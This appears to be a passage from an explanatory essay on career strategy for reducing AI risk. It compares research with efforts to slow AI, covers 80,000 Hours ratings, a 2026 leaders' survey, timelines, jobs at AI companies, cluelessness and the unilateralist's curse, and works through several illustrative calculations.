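Habryka, by contrast, predicted that the vast majority of efforts to buy time would make things worse, especially efforts by people who weren't among the best at thinking about AI and had never built a detailed understanding of the problem. He guessed that some people around the 70th percentile of talent should work harder on buying time.

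An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose 100 average researchers switch to buying time for five years, and together they must delay AI by about 180 days to make up for their lost research. If each causes an expected delay of three days, the total is 300 days, so the switch succeeds. Now suppose ten of them each delay AI by 30 days, while the other 90 each speed it up by two days. The total delay is 120 days, so the switch fails. If only those ten had switched, they would have delayed AI by 300 days and needed only about 18 to make up for their lost research.

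If Habryka is right, it is important to know whether anyone can pick out those ten in advance. Fellowships for new researchers and advocates could help answer this by recording their ratings of all applicants and checking several years later what those applicants achieved. That would show how unequal the results are in each field and whether selectors can predict them.

Measuring harm requires different data. Organisers of talks about AI risk could ask attendees what they believe before and after the talk, and later find out how many took jobs building AI. Legislators' assistants could say anonymously which meetings made them less willing to listen to the next group.

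There is some evidence that persuasion is slow. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites research by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations changed attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, and concludes that one 30-minute meeting with a minister's chief of staff achieves almost nothing and that officials need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people. If so, buying time depends less on a few brilliant persuaders than on many competent ones, which supports Larsen and colleagues. But if one bad meeting can make an office refuse to meet other campaigners, many less competent campaigners would do real damage, which supports Habryka. Neither side had data on how often a bad meeting has this effect.

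### What career advisers and AI safety leaders recommend

80,000 Hours rates several of these careers, though it wrote the reviews at different times.

| Career | Rating | Marked as a key bottleneck in mid-2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | Recommended | No |
| AI policy in the US government | Recommended | No |
| AI safety advocacy | Sometimes recommended, depending on personal fit | No |
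| Technical governance | No separate review yet | Yes |
| Jobs at leading AI companies | "It's complicated" (2023) | Not on the list |

The first three ratings differ less than they appear to. "Recommended" means the career may be the best option for someone well suited to it, and the advocacy rating means it will be the best option for some people whose fit is especially good. In an older version of its list, 80,000 Hours ranked careers roughly by expected impact. In the 2026 version, *Top career paths*, it marks six as key bottlenecks and advises readers to choose from a broad list according to fit. The six include technical governance, which connects technical expertise with policy, and bringing more people into AI safety.

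Leaders in the field gave advocacy a higher priority, calling it the most under-resourced area in a survey. That survey seems to be one that the organisers of a private conference, the Summit on Existential Security, carried out in February 2026. Fifty-nine attendees allowed the organisers to publish their answers. One question asked them to choose up to three of 14 areas that most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by only 15% of the 58 people who answered.

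The survey doesn't show that most safety researchers should change jobs. Respondents chose where extra resources should go, so they may have passed over technical research because it already has more people and money. One respondent, answering a separate question about which kinds of risk deserve more effort, said that slowing or pausing AI should be its own category. The sample is also narrow, because the organisers invited people who already worked on extreme risks. One critic guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking on the subject.

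Other recommendations are similar. Dickens reviewed 34 areas of work and also found advocacy and communication neglected. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that an extra unit of effort now does more good in advocacy than in research, but its author admits to a conflict of interest from running a think tank that does this kind of advocacy.

### How much time is left

The best choice also depends on when dangerous AI arrives. In the May interview, Todd described three possibilities, ranging from artificial general intelligence by 2029 to a decades-long plateau in AI progress. Forecasters he trusts gave about a 10% chance that AI would begin to automate AI research in 2026, and Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that this would happen by the end of 2028. Todd still doesn't think everyone should plan for the earliest date. A new graduate has far less influence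 today than a senior official, so the graduate has more to gain from waiting and building skills.

Suppose the graduate can start work now, or train for three years and then do three times as much each year. Training is better if dangerous AI is more than four and a half years away.

| Time until dangerous AI | Work done by starting now | Work done by training first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 0 |
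| 7 years | 7 | 12 |
| 20 years | 20 | 51 |

Seven years is close to the median answer in the February survey, whose respondents mostly expected an even chance of general AI by about 2033. If the graduate gives the three cases probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%, training first produces an average of about 16 years' worth of work, compared with 8 for starting now. Most of that advantage comes from the longest case. Work might be worth more if time is short, because fewer people would be ready to help, but it would have to be worth about 15 times as much to make starting now the better choice.

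The senior official would gain little from three more years of training and should start now. Todd also thinks many people can move into the field within months. He suggests asking employers what to do in the next three months to become the best candidate for a particular role. If the graduate needs only six months of training, training first becomes the better choice even when dangerous AI is one year away.

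Timelines also affect which jobs suit people who want to buy time. A campaigner who expects dangerous AI in two years can't rely on a law that takes three years to pass. Jobs that can affect decisions sooner, such as testing models or advising a regulator that already has powers, then look better. If there are 20 years left, someone could spend several of them becoming an expert on treaties.

### Jobs inside AI companies

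Some jobs at AI companies, such as alignment research, serve the direct strategy, and some, such as testing, can help to slow a release. Many others mainly make AI more capable. By 2023, 80,000 Hours had asked 22 well-informed people whether someone worried about catastrophe should take a role that advances capabilities. The 11 answers it received, published in *Anonymous advice*, differ sharply.

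One expert said there was no plan for surviving general AI, and considered it unacceptable to publish capabilities advances or do anything else that would attract more people and money. Another thought people in effective altruism worry too much about speeding up AI, because one engineer usually makes little difference and can easily make up for the harm through what they learn and the influence they gain.

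One estimate of how much a single researcher speeds up AI uses the roughly 6,000 authors who attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021. By that count, one more person adds 1/6,000 to the field. If AI progress is proportional to the number of researchers, someone who works on capabilities at an AI company for five years brings dangerous AI forward by about seven hours. In a safety field of 1,000 people, each person then loses seven hours, which adds up to about ten months of one researcher's work. What the person learns at the company could well be worth more than that.

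But another expert pointed out that the best machine learning researchers account for a large share of progress. Someone 50 times as productive as average would bring dangerous AI forward by 15 days and cancel out about 42 researcher-years of safety work, longer than most careers. The number of people driving progress may also be lower than 6,000. If only 1,000 people were advancing capabilities at the leading companies, even an average one would bring AI forward by 1.8 days in five years and cancel out an average safety researcher's work over the same time. These figures should be reduced because the company would usually hire someone else, but the reduction is smallest for the most talented people, who are hardest to replace.

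The kind of work also matters. One expert advised against work that removes a bottleneck to general AI, such as making the training of large models more efficient, unless it clearly helps alignment or comes with careful precautions. The same expert told students not to worry, because most student projects don't end up mattering much. In its 2023 review of jobs at AI companies, 80,000 Hours added marketing, fundraising and commercial roles to the list of jobs to avoid, unless the person is very confident that the company is a force for good.

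Several experts worried about how a capabilities job might change the person who takes it. One expert could imagine somebody joining a company to learn, making friends there, coming to admire the technology and deciding that the danger was exaggerated, all without hearing an argument they would have accepted at the start. That expert would recommend a capabilities job for gaining skills only to someone who stays friends with people who worry about AI and keeps reading about the risks.

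80,000 Hours advises people in these jobs to keep 6 to 12 months of savings so they can afford to leave. That advice may be harder to follow now. An employee whose savings are mostly company shares has a financial reason to hope that AI development doesn't slow.

The main argument for staying is influence inside the company. The expert who thought people worry too much about speeding up AI recommended spending at least 95% of working time on doing the job well, and the rest on asking questions and objecting when something seems wrong, because managers listen more to good performers. Another thought taking a capabilities job to press for safety was worthwhile only if the job was very senior. The July 2026 letter on pacing complicates that advice. More than a thousand employees signed it, and most can't have been senior, so junior staff may have quite a lot of influence together even if each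 has little alone.

One expert made the unusual argument that the most important factor was whether the leading companies could trust one another. The expert considered a capabilities job worthwhile if the person could honestly lower, by one percentage point, one company's estimate of the chance that a rival would betray it. A tenth of a point might be too little. The expert also thought people who can't judge such relationships well should avoid capabilities work altogether. Few employees could reduce distrust that much, though it may be a realistic aim for someone in the safety talks among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

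### When nobody knows whether an action helps

One of the 11 experts listed six effects of working on capabilities and concluded that nobody should be confident in any answer. For example, faster progress leaves less time for alignment research, but also means fewer companies will be building general AI when it matters most. The expert also listed having less time for international politics to change, but didn't know whether that was good or bad.

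The philosopher Hilary Greaves analysed this kind of problem in her 2016 paper "Cluelessness". Any act has distant effects that nobody can foresee. Helping somebody across the road might change when two strangers meet and which children are later born. Greaves argues that we can ignore such effects when deciding what to do, because we have no more reason to expect them to be good than bad, so the two possibilities cancel out. The choice is harder when we have good reasons to expect both large benefits and large harms, and no clear way to weigh them against each other.

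Slowing AI seems to be one of the harder cases to judge. There are specific arguments both that a delay would give researchers time to prevent a catastrophe and that it would create an overhang or help less careful rivals. Nobody knows how to weigh these arguments against each other, but that doesn't mean they cancel out.

If a person can at least put a probability on the sign, they can correct the break-even delay. Suppose a delay does good with probability s and otherwise does equally great harm. Then

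corrected break-even delay = 1.8 days / (2s − 1)

| Chance that a delay helps | Corrected break-even delay |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.3 days |
| 75% | 3.7 days |
| 60% | 9 days |
| 55% | 18 days |
| 50% or less | No delay is long enough |

This table can't settle the choice for someone who thinks the chance is somewhere between 45% and 65%. A research project might also speed up AI, so uncertainty about whether the work helps or harms doesn't automatically favour research. If research is as likely as delay to do harm, the same correction applies to both, and the break-even delay stays at 1.8 days.

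Such a person can still look for work that does good in more of the possible cases. Better tests for dangerous behaviour, for example, are useful both to a company that keeps developing AI and to a government that wants to stop it. Skills that transfer between jobs also help. *Career choice*, an overview of ways to choose a career, notes that Karnofsky has mostly focused on aptitudes, abilities that a person can build in one role and use in many others.

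The order in which people take jobs matters too. According to 80,000 Hours, it's easier to move from government into advocacy than the other way round, and technical researchers can often move into governance later. Some choices are hard to undo, such as donating to one American political party, which can rule a person out of many government jobs when the other is in power. Mistakes in government are also harder to correct than a misguided think tank report, which is one reason 80,000 Hours sees a higher risk of accidental harm in government than in most governance careers.

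### Acting alone

Some harmful actions need only one person. In a 2016 paper, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the resulting problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several people could each publish a dangerous discovery, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

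where n is the number of people. That is 10% for one person, 41% for five and 88% for twenty. Everyone may be careful and well-meaning, but the most optimistic person decides for all of them. One of the anonymous experts described the same danger among AI companies. If several teams each believe they would recognise an unsafe system in time, the team that is most wrong could destroy the world.

Someone who is alone in favouring an action should take the others' reluctance as evidence that they may have made a mistake. 80,000 Hours similarly advises people considering jobs at AI companies to discuss a role with others before taking it. The unilateralist's curse applies to a campaigner who plans a publicity stunt that could discredit a whole movement. It's less of a problem for someone drafting a law, because many other people have to agree before the law takes effect.

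Waiting for everyone to agree has the opposite fault, because it can stop useful projects. If any one of twenty people can veto a useful project, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, somebody will block it 88% of the time. It's better to ask several well-informed people and give weight to what most of them think, especially when a mistake would be hard to reverse.

None of these calculations justifies breaking the law. Multiplying a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe by an enormous benefit could make almost any crime look worthwhile. 80,000 Hours calls lawbreaking and violence on behalf of AI safety immoral and ineffective. Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz, who are among the people most worried about superintelligent AI, have also written that only lawful means can prevent it.

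### Why a group should spread its people

A person usually has to choose one job, but a group of people who want to reduce AI risk can do several at once. Even if they all agree that campaigning is slightly better at the moment, they shouldn't all become campaigners.

Suppose there are ten people, and each person's research would do as much good as delaying AI by 1.8 days. The first to switch to campaigning would cause an expected delay of 2.4 days, the second 2.2, the third 2.0 and so on, because the earliest campaigners take the best opportunities. The total would be worth 15 days of delay if all ten campaigned and 18 if all ten did research. The best result is 19.2 days, with three people campaigning and seven doing research.

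Ten people may read the same advice and each decide separately to be the first campaigner. Larsen and colleagues considered this risk in 2022 but thought too many people were unlikely to leave alignment research, because the field's culture favoured it so heavily. People can reduce the risk by telling employers and one another what they plan to do. The right split between the paths will also change as people move, so advice about where the next person should go can quickly become outdated.

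Spreading out also helps a group respond to new evidence. If China and the United States suddenly agree to talk, nobody can hire 200 experienced treaty negotiators in a month, but a group that already has ten can train more. One of the anonymous experts similarly wanted people worried about AI to learn a much wider range of technical specialities, because fields that once seemed too far from the danger, such as interpretability, later became central to safety research.

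Who should do which job depends on comparative advantage, or how much good each person gives up by taking one job over the other. Suppose one of two friends could do 10 researcher-years of good through research or 8 through campaigning, while the other could do 5 or 4.8. Both would do more good through research. But if there is room for only one researcher and one campaigner, the second friend should campaign, because that gives up only 0.2 researcher-years of good, while the first friend would give up 2.
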